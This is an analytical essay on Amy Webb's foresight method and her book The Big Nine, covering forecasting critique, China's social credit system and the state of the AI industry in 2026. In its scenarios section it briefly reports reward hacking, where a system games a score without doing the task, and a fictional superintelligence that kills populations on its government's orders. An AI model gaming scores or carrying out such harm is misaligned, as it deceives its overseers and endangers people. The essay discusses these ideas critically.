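# Amy Webb's The Big Nine and her scenario forecasts for AI

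## Amy Webb and her method of forecasting

Amy Webb is an American futurist, author and business consultant. Her 2019 book *The Big Nine* is about nine companies, six American and three Chinese, that in her view were shaping artificial intelligence. She began as a journalist. On the FUTURES Podcast's *Think Like a Futurist w/ Amy Webb*, she recalled reporting from Tokyo and China in the mid-1990s, where she saw early phones with cameras and internet connections but could not convince her editors that anyone would ever publish a grainy picture from one. After leaving the newsroom, she set up a lab that built prototypes of news products and read Alvin Toffler and the futurists before him. In 2006 she founded a consulting firm, the Future Today Institute, which by February 2025 had been renamed the Future Today Strategy Group.

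Webb also teaches strategic foresight at New York University's Stern School of Business. Strategic foresight is the practice of working out several plausible futures to make better decisions now. According to the Milken Institute's short biography *Amy Webb*, she has advised three White House administrations and also advises Congress, the European Union and the United Nations. The World Economic Forum says she has also advised "a significant portion of the Fortune 100".

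Webb is a futurist, a trade with no licence or exam. Palatucci (2025), a director at Webb's firm, points out in *How to Spot a Strategist* that anyone can use the title. Palatucci traces the firm's branch of the trade to Herman Kahn, who wrote scenarios of nuclear war at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, and to Pierre Wack, who took the technique to the oil company Shell in the 1970s. A scenario here is a detailed story of one plausible future. Webb added a set of steps for developing one.

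### The six steps

Webb set out the method in *The Signals Are Talking* (2016) and condensed it in a 2017 MIT Sloan Management Review article, *The Flare and Focus of Successful Futurists*. "Flare and focus" comes from Stanford's design school. A team collects ideas broadly, narrows its focus to judge them, then broadens it again. Webb thinks companies fail when one temperament dominates. Her example is BlackBerry, whose smartphone business declined partly because of an inability to reconcile different views, according to the publisher O'Reilly's summary of the article. Four of the method's six steps are for finding a trend, meaning a lasting direction of change, and the other two are for deciding what to do about it.

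Webb starts her search at the fringe, by which she means the places where hackers experiment, academics test ideas and engineers build prototypes. She looks for signals, or early signs of change, and maps them in what she calls a fringe sketch. According to the Future Today Institute's *Identifying Signals and Trends Fringe Sketching*, a team fills a digital whiteboard with nodes (events, technologies, social habits, open questions), including nearly everything anyone thinks of, and draws lines between each node and those most closely related to it. Webb told the FUTURES Podcast about an auto company that wanted to know the future of cars. She would have it ask instead about "people, pets and objects moving around", so that the sketch would cover drones as well as cars.

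Looking beyond what one already knows is probably the most useful habit in Webb's method. Kenneth Olsen, who founded Digital Equipment Corporation, said in 1977 that nobody had any reason to keep a computer at home. According to a *Book Review* (2017) of *The Signals Are Talking*, Webb thinks Olsen could not see past his own frame of reference while Atari and Commodore were building personal computers. But a team can also include too much. When nearly everything goes on the map, it records what the team had already read about, and a second team would draw a different one.

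Next the team looks for patterns in six categories, which form the acronym CIPHER. The Future Today Institute's *2022 Tech trend* (2022) defines a contradiction as two opposing forces at work at once, an inflection as a major turning point, and a practice as a behaviour that is catching on. A hack is a use that the makers never intended, an extreme is a technology at a new limit, where its use might change, and a rarity is an event that hardly anyone would have expected. Drones in 2016 fit these categories easily. According to Porchlight Books' *The Signals Are Talking*, Webb had used her drone to look for a leak in her roof and to show her neighbourhood association which streets were still full of snow. Those uses would count as hacks, perhaps on their way to becoming a practice. Amazon's first drone delivery to a customer, near Cambridge in England that December, could count as an inflection.

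Webb's method produces candidate trends too easily, because its categories are broad enough to cover almost any news item. Webb herself said on the podcast that the brain looks for patterns and then fits them into a story.

The third step is to attack the candidate trends, or, as Webb put it, to "eviscerate everything that you know". Porchlight Books lists the marks of a trend that survives: a basic human need drives it, with new technology as the catalyst; it is timely but lasts; it evolves as it emerges; and it starts as unconnected dots on the fringe that move towards the mainstream. Her standard example, which she was still using in 2026 on Masters of Scale's *Trends are not enough*, is Foursquare, the app that gave people badges for "checking in" at places. Companies paid for custom badges. The badges were a fad, and the underlying trend was location-based services. It is a good example,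 but an easy one in hindsight, because we now know which part lasted. A team looking at parcel drones in 2016 could have identified a human need but would have had to guess whether the trend would last.

Fourth, the team estimates the trend's timing, which Webb calls its ETA. Shortform's *PDF Summary* reports a comparison with a GPS unit, which the team's method somewhat resembles because it considers both progress inside the companies concerned and outside events, such as a new government or a natural disaster. The estimate should help an organisation decide whether to act now or wait. In 2017 Webb said that her young daughter would probably belong to the last group of people who had to learn to drive. Children who were five that year turned fourteen in 2026, so it should be possible to check the claim within a few years. For it to be right, self-driving cars would have to be able to go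 nearly everywhere by the early 2030s.

Outside events can invalidate the estimate. Ryssdal and Bodnar (2016), in *What it means to be a futurist*, record Webb saying that her firm had to rewrite about 40 per cent of its annual report on trends for the year ahead after that year's American election. Her admission gives some idea of the margin of error, since the election had a known date and two likely winners.

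Next, the team writes its stories, which Webb sorts into probable, plausible and possible futures. *Book Review* gives her transport examples. In the probable future, highways control the cars, using the sensors in each one to avoid accidents. In the plausible one, people travel short distances along a "skyway" in flying discs that seat one, two or four. Teleportation belongs in the possible category because the known laws of the universe would have to change first. Porchlight Books retells a longer story about drones, in which regulators zone the sky for private and commercial use, the zones become invisible drone highways, cities in the plains and the Midwest spread outwards, and American agriculture dies. The company then picks a strategy with such futures in mind.

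One problem is that each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true. If each of those four links has a 70 per cent chance once the one before it has happened, the whole chain has a 24 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

The last step tests the strategy against a checklist whose initials spell FUTURE. According to Shortform, managers ask whether the strategy is based on the trend, whether it has the backing of key people, and whether rivals could copy it. They also ask whether the company can track the trend and measure results, whether staff and customers will feel the urgency, and whether the plan can change course and survive new devices or networks. These questions would be useful to a retailer planning drone delivery, but the retailer could answer all of them well and still have the trend wrong, because only the question about tracking tests the forecast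 against events.

Publishers Weekly's review of *The Signals Are Talking* (2016) dismissed the method, counting up its rules, steps and acronyms and calling the result "a tangle of vague truisms". That seems too harsh on two steps that many companies skip, which are asking a wider question at the start and challenging one's own candidate trends midway through. The criticism is fair about the weighing, because Webb tells a team what to look at but leaves the team to decide how much each thing counts.

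### From six steps to ten

By 2022 the Future Today Institute was teaching seven steps. In the new first step, the team defines its question, time horizon and stakeholders. The new last step is backcasting, in which the team chooses the future it wants and works backwards to the decisions that would lead there. For example, a city that wanted no private cars in its centre by 2040 would work out what had to be true in 2035, then in 2030, and eventually what to include in next year's budget. On Metacast's *Using Foresight—Not Prediction—to Guide Strategy* (2022), Webb recommended backcasting over forecasting and told planners to picture time as a cone that widens from today, because uncertainty grows with distance. A planner could backcast well without thinking the preferred future likely or being good at prediction.

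Webb introduced the ten-step version in January 2024 in *Bringing True Strategic Foresight Back to Business*, a Harvard Business Review article that says strategy and foresight were once the same discipline and should be again. The World Economic Forum (2024) republished a version of the article. In the ten-step method, AI now helps search for signals, and trends get scores for momentum, trajectory and disruptive potential. Uncertainties, which the book covered under timing, have their own step, with a checklist that runs from social and regulatory factors to wild cards. For the hypotheses that follow, Webb recommends Monte Carlo simulation among other tools. In this technique, a computer runs a model many times with varying inputs and counts how often each outcome occurs. Forecasters write scenarios only after these steps, and they write each one for the particular executive who will use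 it. The remaining four steps, from an analysis of strengths and weaknesses to new performance metrics, are close to ordinary corporate planning.

Future Today Strategy Group's *Our Approach* describes the firm's current process, which also has ten steps, but different ones. Scenarios are now the fourth step, and the last six deal with the company's identity, trade-offs, capabilities, order of moves, capital and governance. In the book, four of the six steps were for finding the trend. The emphasis has shifted from working out what may happen to telling a client what to do about it. Backcasting is not named among the ten steps. In *How do we do what we do?*, from 2025, the firm reserved it for its "more in-depth engagements".

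### Can a scenario be wrong?

Publishers Weekly's reviewer picked out two of Webb's forecasts as bizarre: that drones would make America depend on imported food, and that pods on magnetic rails would replace airplanes. Ten years later people still fly, but as the reviewer reports them, neither forecast has a date or a probability, so it will never be possible to tell whether Webb was wrong. The main objection to scenario work in general is that its forecasts can't be checked. Writing several scenarios makes this worse, because when a book describes an optimistic, a pragmatic and a catastrophic future, as *The Big Nine* does, almost anything that happens will look a bit like one of them.

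Scored forecasting rules out that escape because the forecaster must give a probability for a question with a deadline and a clear yes-or-no answer. For example, a forecaster might give an 80 per cent probability that drones will be delivering parcels in ten American cities by the end of next year. The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. If the deliveries happen, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If they don't, it is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

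One question proves very little about a forecaster's skill. If a forecaster says 80 per cent on ten questions and eight come true, the average score is 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 from saying 50 per cent every time. If only five come true, the average is 0.34, which is worse.

Most of Webb's forecasts lack the information needed to score them this way. The blurb for her appearance on TWiT's *The Signals Are Talking* (2017) described her as a futurist "who has only been wrong once", without giving the total number of forecasts. Palatucci warns clients against anyone who makes definitive predictions, especially with exact dates. The warning about certainty is sound, but a forecast with an exact date can still express uncertainty, for example by giving a 60 per cent probability. Without the date, the client cannot find out how good the forecaster was.

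In HuffPost's 2019 interview *Is The Answer To Facebook Google Amazon, More Facebook Google Amazon?*, Webb called it "mathematically impossible" to figure out how the future will turn out. She said it could be done for something discrete, like an election, but that there are too many variables where technology meets everyday life. That is true of the future as a whole, but a scenario contains many discrete events, such as a law passing, a company merging or a product reaching a million homes, and each could be given a probability, just as an election can. In the same interview, Webb still ranked her three futures, saying that the optimistic one would probably not happen and that the catastrophic one was "looking more and more plausible". Stating these probabilities as numbers would have committed her to little more, and would have let readers track how they changed.

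In 2016 Webb told Ryssdal that futurists forecast and do not predict, but by 2024 she was calling a scenario "a form of prediction." In the Harvard Business Review article, as reprinted by the World Economic Forum, she complained that telling a chief executive a scenario is a "forecast, not a prediction" makes it seem less relevant to the business. She also wrote that the goal "isn't to be right or wrong" but to refine what the company does, so she wants scenarios to have the authority of predictions without being judged on their accuracy.

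A better defence of scenarios is that they improve decisions. A board that has rehearsed an oil embargo may act faster in a real one, however unlikely the embargo seemed beforehand, and Palatucci credits Wack's scenarios with helping Shell through the oil shocks of the 1970s. Scoring is also of little use for a story that runs for fifty years. But this defence requires evidence that companies that use scenarios decide better than companies that don't, and Webb offers success stories instead. A favourite is Schibsted, the Norwegian media company, which saw in the 1990s that the internet threatened its print advertising and built a digital advertising business early. Webb's firm advises Schibsted but did not exist in the 1990s, so the case is not evidence for her method in particular. It is also weak evidence for foresight in general, because it is a single case that she chose after it had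 succeeded.

### What "quantitative" can mean

Webb has a commercial interest in her method. The clients she mentions in the 2024 article include insurers, investment banks, hotel chains and drug companies, and she told Masters of Scale that chief executives ask her firm where to place their next billion-dollar bet. On Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Convergence* in 2026, she said of the technology companies, "We work with most of them", which very probably includes some of the nine in her book. The article criticizes other people's foresight for weak research and stale templates, then prescribes a process she calls "unique and specific, but effective". Given her commercial interest, the article is partly an advertisement. That doesn't make her wrong, but her claim that the process is effective needs evidence.

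She also calls herself a "quantitative futurist". The label is fair in that her method uses numerical data. Trends get scores, and the Future Today Institute wrote in 2022 that it used the CIPHER categories in regression models, which estimate one quantity from others. But outsiders cannot check the results, because the firm has not published the models or said what they estimate, from what data, and with how much error. Webb said in 2017 that she had just made all her research free to use, and the OECD lists eleven of the firm's tools from 2020 under an open licence. These tools, which include CIPHER and a guide to calculating how fast a trend is moving, are worksheets and instructions. By 2025 the firm was describing the whole approach as Webb's "proprietary methodology". Palatucci advises anyone hiring a futurist to ask whether a proprietary method is open to public evaluation, and to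 treat a "black box" as a red flag.

The firm's use of Monte Carlo simulations, which produce probabilities, makes it odder that the firm publishes none. If it runs them on the futures it writes about, it already has the kind of numbers that Webb told HuffPost nobody could work out, and it could publish a few with dates.

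## The argument of The Big Nine: who controls AI, and under what pressure

In *The Big Nine* (March 2019), Webb argues that nine companies hold most of the talent, data and computing power behind AI, and that they work under the wrong pressures. The American companies answer to investors and the Chinese ones to their government, so both put speed before safety. The people who build the systems also resemble one another, and Webb thinks they pass their own values on to everybody else.

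### Nine companies, two kinds of pressure

Six of the nine are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), IBM and Apple, whose initials Webb rearranges into "G-MAFIA". The other three are Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, which the business press already called the BAT. Axios' *The companies that broke AI may be the ones to fix it* (2019) put the nine's combined value at about $4.9 trillion and reported that they employed most of the world's top AI talent, then a few thousand people. On GZERO Media's *Big Brother is Watching You*, Webb said they also had most of the patents, the best university partnerships, and their own chips and programming frameworks. The book gives user numbers to indicate how much data the companies have. According to those in Porchlight Books' *The Big Nine*, a billion people a month used Tencent's WeChat, and 665 million searched with Baidu on their phones in 2017.

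Webb expected everyone else to become dependent on these companies. TechTalks' *The future of AI depends on 9 companies* (2020) quotes her forecast that "sometime in the next decade" the rest of the field would converge on a few G-MAFIA systems. In Rotman Insights Hub's *The future of AI*, she said that even their open-source tools are hard to leave once adopted. Developers have switched tools more easily than she suggested, but still within the nine. Google's TensorFlow was a leading framework for building neural networks when Webb wrote, and within a few years most researchers had left it for Facebook's PyTorch.

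Her evidence for investor pressure is mostly anecdotal. In Marketplace's *An artificial intelligence battle is coming between the U.S. and China* (2019), she complained that Wall Street expects a product every quarter, "as though you can schedule R&D". On PBS's *Author Amy Webb on Her New Book* (2019), she said that this leaves the companies no time to model risks or test systems in isolation. Her main example is an earnings call in early 2019, when Google disclosed heavy research spending and investors were alarmed by the effect on its margins. She told Rotman that Google would probably shift direction as a result. Any such shift did not reduce research and development spending, which rose at Google's parent, Alphabet, from $21 billion in 2018 to $49 billion in 2024.

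AI companies did rush, but they did so even without pressure from the stock market. OpenAI set off the race to build chatbots when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. At the time, it had no publicly traded shares and a non-profit board controlled it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded with safety as its stated purpose, spent years competing with it as a private company. Both needed investors' money, so Webb's general point about finance still holds. But quarterly earnings can't be the main cause of the rush, and rivalry between laboratories seems to be enough to explain it.

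For China, Webb's evidence is that Beijing decides which company works on what. She told Rotman that the government had assigned autonomous driving to Baidu and health to Tencent. This is decent evidence that the government controls the companies but much weaker evidence that it rushes them, because it can also use that control to hold them back. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was to start. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August, after official approval.

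Webb also thought the division of labour gave China an advantage, since it avoids duplicated work. Econlib, an economics website, objected that competition has a good record in innovation, and that a country needs a way to correct its mistakes rather than the right vision of the future. Events over the next few years supported the objection. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's strongest AI developers, were both founded in 2023, and neither was among the champions Beijing had picked when Webb wrote.

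### Builders who resemble one another

Webb describes the people who build AI as tribes whose members are affluent, highly educated, mostly male, and from the same universities. AI and Faith's *The Big Nine* notes that she considers their politics and religion as well as their sex and race. She thinks the narrowing starts early, and Inside Higher Ed reads the book as largely an indictment of universities, which teach computer science students plenty of mathematics and programming but little ethics. According to Porchlight Books, the companies then narrow the group further because their hiring software marks down applicants who took courses outside AI.

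Webb's claim that the builders are alike is easier to accept than her claim that their likeness affects the software. For the second claim she relies on Conway's law, a programmer's observation from 1968 that systems tend to reflect the organisations that design them. Goodreads' *The Big Nine Quotes* includes her main support for the law, a Harvard Business School study that compared programs written for the same purpose by tightly controlled teams and by loose open-source ones. The study found that loosely organised teams write more modular code, with parts that depend less on one another. This finding about the structure of code has no obvious connection with sexism or religion.

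Her best-known example is Word2vec, a Google system that represents each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result whose nearest word, other than those three, is "queen". The same arithmetic gave "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse". Google had trained this version on news articles, so the bias came from what journalists wrote and from the world they wrote about. A team of women from anthropology departments would have got the same result from the same articles. The test was also flawed. Malvina Nissim and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the usual software excludes the question's words from its answers, so it could not have returned "doctor" for the mother, whatever the data.

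Webb's claim is more convincing in a weaker form, that similar builders fail to notice problems that others would see at once. Joy Buolamwini, a Black researcher at MIT, began testing commercial face analysis programs after such software failed to detect her face. *Gender Shades* (2018), her paper with Timnit Gebru, found that the programs, including IBM's, got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong up to 34.7 per cent of the time, against at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Webb told GZERO that IBM tried to do better by collecting millions of photographs from the website Flickr to get more diverse faces, and that some of the people in them were upset that nobody had asked their permission.

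### Webb's case on China

The published excerpt, Webb's *China and the AI Edge*, gives several reasons to worry about Beijing. One is its ambitious plan, announced in July 2017, to lead the world in AI by 2030, with a domestic industry that Dahunsi's *Book Summary* puts at $150 billion or more. Webb adds her own firm's estimate, from late 2017, that AI could boost China's economy by 28 per cent by 2035, or about 1.4 per cent a year over eighteen years. This estimate will be hard to check even in 2035, because someone would have to work out how large the economy would have been without AI.

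Another reason is military. Webb describes surveillance drones that flap like white birds, which more than thirty Chinese military and government agencies had used. She thinks future wars will be "fought by code", with one side wrecking the other's economy rather than its cities. She contrasts the American military, which she says insists on a human in the loop, with a Chinese general who urged his country to seize the chance to "change paradigms". The contrast is weak because the general's remark, as she quotes it, isn't about human control, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is a looser requirement than a human in the loop.

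Her third worry is that China is exporting its technology and data policies. Through the Belt and Road Initiative, China lends other countries money for roads, bridges and ports, and Webb told Rotman that 58 pilot countries were also getting technology such as 5G networks, fibre and smart cameras. The excerpt's strongest example is Tanzania, which took Chinese technical help and adopted many of China's data policies. A senior Tanzanian official praised the way China had blocked foreign media and replaced them with "homegrown sites". Webb also asks whether China might export social credit, and whether you would know if you had a score, but unlike with censorship and cameras, she gives no example of such an export.

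### Social credit on closer inspection

Social credit is central to Webb's case, and her main example is Rongcheng, a coastal city. Each of its 740,000 adults started with 1,000 points. A heroic act might earn 30 points, and running a red light deducted 5. People's totals determined their grades, which ran from A+++ to D. Someone with an A could rent a public bicycle free for 90 minutes, while someone with a C might have to pay a deposit first. Webb writes that the scheme "has already proven that AI works", but nothing in her description of the points requires AI, since a clerk could keep the totals in a ledger.

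Webb presents Rongcheng as part of a national score that decides who can borrow, travel or send a child to a particular school. China did not introduce that score, and *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report by MERICS, a German research institute on China, says that a unified score was not part of the original plan. The government was building files on whether people and companies obeyed the law. By May 2022, when MERICS updated its findings, the pilots that used points to steer behaviour beyond what the law required had ended or become voluntary. The stories about travel and schools had a basis in a blacklist that Chinese courts keep of people who ignore judgments against them. People on it can't buy plane tickets or pay for expensive private schools. The penalty is harsh, but it comes from a court order and doesn't depend on a running total of good and bad deeds.

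Later work describes a much more fragmented system than Webb does. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford brief on a 2024 study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, describes many experiments by different agencies. In the scheme Liu and Rona-Tas analysed, officials got more rewards and more surveillance than ordinary citizens, and rural residents got more of the penalties. Kuo (2024), in *Social Credit System in China*, distinguishes a database of financial credit records from a tool for legal and political compliance. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* attributes the fragmentation partly to a lack of common standards for what data to gather and how to format it, and reports a severe backlash from Chinese lawyers. A Leiden dissertation, *Trust is good, control is better*, finds that the Party's technological vision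 often clashed with what local governments could carry out.

In late 2026, a Chinese legal scholar still described automation of the social credit system as a future danger, whereas Webb thought that in Shanghai the future had "already arrived". According to IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026), the scholar thinks adding AI would greatly improve the government's ability to monitor citizens and could create a large-scale surveillance system. The national law on social credit was also still not enacted in January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*.

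Webb was more accurate about companies. She pointed out that Rongcheng graded them as well, and told PBS that a corporate score might one day affect trade and tariffs. In March 2026 the State Council's General Office released its *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026), so evaluating companies is now national policy. Webb made a larger forecast in *Amy Webb on the Future of AI* (Lew, 2019), saying that without social credit scores, Americans "could get locked out from the global economy" within a decade. That looks very unlikely to happen by 2029.

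Police surveillance in Xinjiang was much closer to the automated repression Webb feared than the bicycle deposits in Rongcheng were. The excerpt gives one sentence to the police system, called the Integrated Joint Operations Program, and says that it detects deviations such as jaywalking. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the system's mobile app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and found that police used it to pick out people for investigation, for reasons that included using too much electricity or avoiding the neighbours. Some of those people ended up in detention camps.

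### The nine in December 2026

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why the AI economy is like a bad dating app*, credits Webb with naming nine giants that would dominate a world of AI and technological cold war. Her forecast of a cold war has held up better than her list of companies. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, ranked Google's model third in November, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Of these three developers, only Google was on Webb's list. Apple, which was also on it, agreed in January 2026 to build its next models on Google's. In China, Alibaba is still a leading developer, but DeepSeek and Moonshot have joined it.

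OpenAI was easy to underrate in 2019 because it had no search engine, phone or online shop, and so had almost none of the customer data that Webb thought decisive. It trained its language models mostly on text from the public web. In February 2019, three weeks before *The Big Nine* came out, it announced GPT-2, which could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. Webb's method involves looking for early signs like this at the fringe.

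The list also has no chip makers. When GZERO asked Webb about other companies, she said people often wondered why Huawei was missing, and answered that it only made components for the ecosystem. By 2026 the supply of those components was a main limit on how much AI anyone could build. Nvidia sells most of the chips American companies use to train their models, and Huawei is China's main hope of replacing Nvidia's chips.

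The old giants on the list have a lot of influence over the new laboratories but don't control them, so their ties are only a partial defence of the list. In October 2025 Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Alibaba had bought about 36 per cent of Moonshot. The laboratories also rent much of their computing from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. But when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft, its largest investor, learned of it just before the public did. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow, which helped to reverse the decision, and within five days OpenAI had taken Altman back.

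Google had even less formal power over Anthropic. The New York Times reported in 2025, citing court filings, that Google owned 14 per cent of the company but had no voting rights or board seat. The laboratories also rent computing power from several companies. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025, although Microsoft was its biggest backer. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, became a leading laboratory without a technology giant as its parent. Webb was right that AI would need enormous resources and that few companies could supply them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, three of her nine, still supply much of what the laboratories need, while IBM has little influence over the direction of the leading models.

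The same rankings count against her statement that China was "dangerously far ahead of the West". Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, but these trail the leading American models by some months. The gap in computing is wider. Epoch AI (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, so the national gap could be smaller or larger. But the reasons Epoch AI gave apply to the whole country. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same work.

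In fairness to Webb, the sentence comes from her passage on war by code, and she based it on China's "unified march" rather than on any measure of its models. A ranking of chatbots doesn't settle who could better disable an enemy's power grid, but she offered no measure of that either. Her evidence for Western weakness was that Google staff had rebelled against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, and that officials were slow to accept her view of future wars. Even if this shows that China was better organised than its rivals, it could still have been behind them.

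### Leniency and the two-country frame

Webb calls the nine companies "our best hope for the future", and several readers found this too kind. Science News' *Nine companies are steering the future of artificial intelligence* remarks that she generally holds them to account but sometimes defends them. When HuffPost's interviewer put the complaint to her, Webb conceded that her faith "may seem a bit Pollyanna-ish" but said that the people who run these companies want more than profit. Her examples were self-driving cars, which could reduce road deaths, and the health divisions of Apple, Google and Amazon. When the interviewer said that driverless trains already exist and that the money might do more good in public transport, she began her answer with "I don't know" and went on to talk about regulation.

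Her better reply is that the problem is systemic, so the motives of the people in charge matter less than the pressure from shareholders. But if motives matter little, good motives are no reason to trust the companies. She seems to have partly recognized this. When Marketplace asked what in Facebook's history suggested that it would put humanity first, she answered "Nothing" and said she was counting on the fear of regulation. Her firm has also worked for most of the big technology companies, which is another reason to want more evidence than her impression of the people there.

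ProSPER, a group at Washington University that read the book in 2022, thought Webb was "extremely forgiving" of the American companies and too critical of the Chinese ones. It noted that even in her optimistic future, nearly everyone hands all their personal information to the Big Nine, which it thought was much like the social credit system she condemns. Webb had partly conceded this in 2019, when GZERO's host said that what was happening in America was very similar to social credit. She agreed and added, "It's just not as codified." That difference matters more than she allowed, because an American who dislikes Amazon's records can shop elsewhere, with some trouble, while a person on a Chinese court's blacklist cannot choose another court.

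The group also felt that all three of Webb's scenarios amounted to a cold war between the United States and China. HuffPost had similarly objected that readers from anywhere else could only pick a side, and that the sides were not so separate, since Apple had agreed to store its Chinese customers' data with a state-owned company. Webb answered that she doubted any technology could get rid of nation states, and that people tend to drift back towards authoritarian rule. That is a fair reason to consider states, but it doesn't explain why only two of them should count. In April 2021, as Kuo notes, the European Commission proposed banning the use of AI for social credit, and the ban has since become law across the European Union.

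## The three scenarios to 2069 and Webb's proposals

Webb told HuffPost that her optimistic future follows from the best decisions available today, her pragmatic one from keeping the status quo, and her catastrophic one from the worst decisions. Life in the optimistic future is therefore not necessarily wonderful. Each scenario has stages in 2029, 2049 and 2069.

The pragmatic and catastrophic futures are hard to tell apart. Webb told HuffPost that people in the catastrophic future had all the evidence and chose badly anyway, but she told Rotman Insights Hub that they had "missed all the signals". These accounts call for different remedies, because the first describes recklessness and the second ignorance. Science News described the worst case as the companies continuing business as usual, which is close to Webb's definition of the pragmatic future.

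In spring 2019 Webb gave Rotman odds of 10 per cent for the optimistic future, 50 per cent for the pragmatic one and 40 per cent for the catastrophic one. She rarely gives numbers, but these are hard to interpret. The pragmatic and catastrophic scenarios both end with a Chinese superintelligence controlling or destroying America, so her odds, taken literally, give that a 90 per cent chance by 2069. She was more likely rating the decisions in each scenario than its ending. She also told PBS that the likely future was "somewhere between" pragmatic and catastrophic, which is hard to reconcile with separate odds for each.

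### Three decisions and their endings

In the optimistic future, a coalition of American companies and democratic governments decides in 2023 to treat AI as a public good. According to VentureBeat (2019), federal research money then grows until the companies no longer have to obsess over shareholders, and the coalition puts economic pressure on governments that use AI for surveillance. The coalition becomes GAIA, the Global Alliance on Intelligence Augmentation. By 2029 people are "comfortably nudged", a heading listed in Bob Morris's review of the book. Artificial general intelligence, or AI that can handle most kinds of thinking, arrives later. According to notes on the book by the Slovenian website Principus, researchers stop asking whether such a system thinks like a human and instead test what it contributes, including whether it can read a room.

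Reviewers differ on whether China joins GAIA in this scenario. Mal Warwick on Books says it stays out and loses influence, while ProSPER says it joins. Both accounts can be true if China first stays out and then, as ProSPER describes, runs into such economic trouble that it gives up its authoritarian agenda to join. By the end, GAIA and the companies are limiting how fast AI can improve itself. Such a limit fails if one capable country ignores it, which may be why China has to be a member in this scenario.

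In the pragmatic future, people acknowledge AI's problems but make only minor changes, because nobody wants to lose money or take an unpopular position. Webb calls the results "paper cuts", small harms that add up. One is reward hacking, in which a system finds a trick that earns a high score without doing the task properly. By 2029 American life runs on two incompatible operating systems, one from Google and one that Apple and Amazon build together. AI's nudges have become so persistent that they amount to nagging. By 2049 Facebook has dropped out, and Microsoft mostly maintains old systems. China, meanwhile, colonises southern Africa and parts of Asia and no longer depends on Western trade. American companies never secured their AI against attack, and China uses the weaknesses to take over. By 2069 Americans live in the "Digitally Occupied States of America", where China can control their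 banks, hospitals and refrigerators.

In the catastrophic scenario, nobody plans. The companies keep competing, consumers keep buying gadgets, and by 2029 most Americans belong to Google, Apple or Amazon households. China expands into Latin America and locks the West out of its systems. Lights go off at random and satellites drift. According to AI and Faith, people blame the manufacturers until security experts trace the faults to China. American medicine comes to rely on injected nanorobots, which worsen overpopulation by lengthening lives. In 2069, with more than ten billion people on Earth and resources running out, China builds a superintelligence that uses flaws in the nanorobots to kill the populations of America and its allies.

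This superintelligence is oddly obedient. In the optimistic future, an alliance of governments has to slow AI down before it becomes smarter than people. In the catastrophic one, Beijing rushes ahead without any such limit and tells its system to kill hundreds of millions of people, and the system does it. Webb does recognise the danger of losing control of AI, since a passage that TechTalks quotes lists general AI and superintelligence as possible causes of an apocalypse, separately from Chinese oppression. But both of her bad endings are about the wrong government controlling AI rather than everyone losing control of it.

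### One record, three owners

All three scenarios include a personal data record, or PDR, which makes them easier to compare. Webb expects this single file to combine a person's purchases, health, schooling, location and legal history. She thinks the email address people use to log in to almost everything is already a primitive version.

In the optimistic future, you own your record and decide how private it is. Companies look after it, but you can withdraw a company's access at any time. The record works with every company's products, and its common format also leads to a common format for medical files, so a hospital can read your last doctor's notes.

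In the pragmatic future, your record is tied to one company's products. You lease your devices instead of buying them, and the subscription includes access to your own record. If your record is with Google and the clinic you need uses the Apple and Amazon system, you may have trouble getting treatment. You have the same problem with banks and travel.

In the catastrophic future, the companies own the record and turn it into a score. Apple families tend to be rich, Google families range from wealthy to middle class, and Amazon families are poor but have free gadgets. Amazon also owns public housing. Mal Warwick quotes one of the book's sillier details, in which the system records your "noncompliance" if you skip the weekly infrared sauna. Webb gave GZERO Media a more believable example, in which an Amazon home keeps the garage door shut on a nice day because you could walk the mile to work.

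Webb also suggested to GZERO that companies pay people fractions of a penny each time their data changes hands. She called this a different approach to universal basic income, which would help people who lose their jobs to automation, and said it wouldn't cost the companies much. But payments large enough to support those people would cost the companies a lot. If Meta had paid out its entire 2024 revenue of about $165 billion, each of the 3.35 billion people who used its apps every day would have received roughly $49 for the year, which is too little to live on.

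No company is publicly known to have a complete PDR on anyone yet. The closest thing to the optimistic version is probably the European Union's digital identity wallet, a phone app that stores official documents such as diplomas and lets the holder choose what to share. EU law requires every member state to offer one by the end of 2026. The wallet holds far less than Webb's PDR would, and it exists because of regulation, which she wanted to avoid.

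### Details that are already due

The decision of 2023 did not happen as Webb wrote it, though companies and governments did cooperate to some extent that year. In July, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and by July 2024 all six of Webb's American companies had signed. In November 2023, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. But these promises were not binding, and the companies did not receive enough public money to stop depending on their investors.

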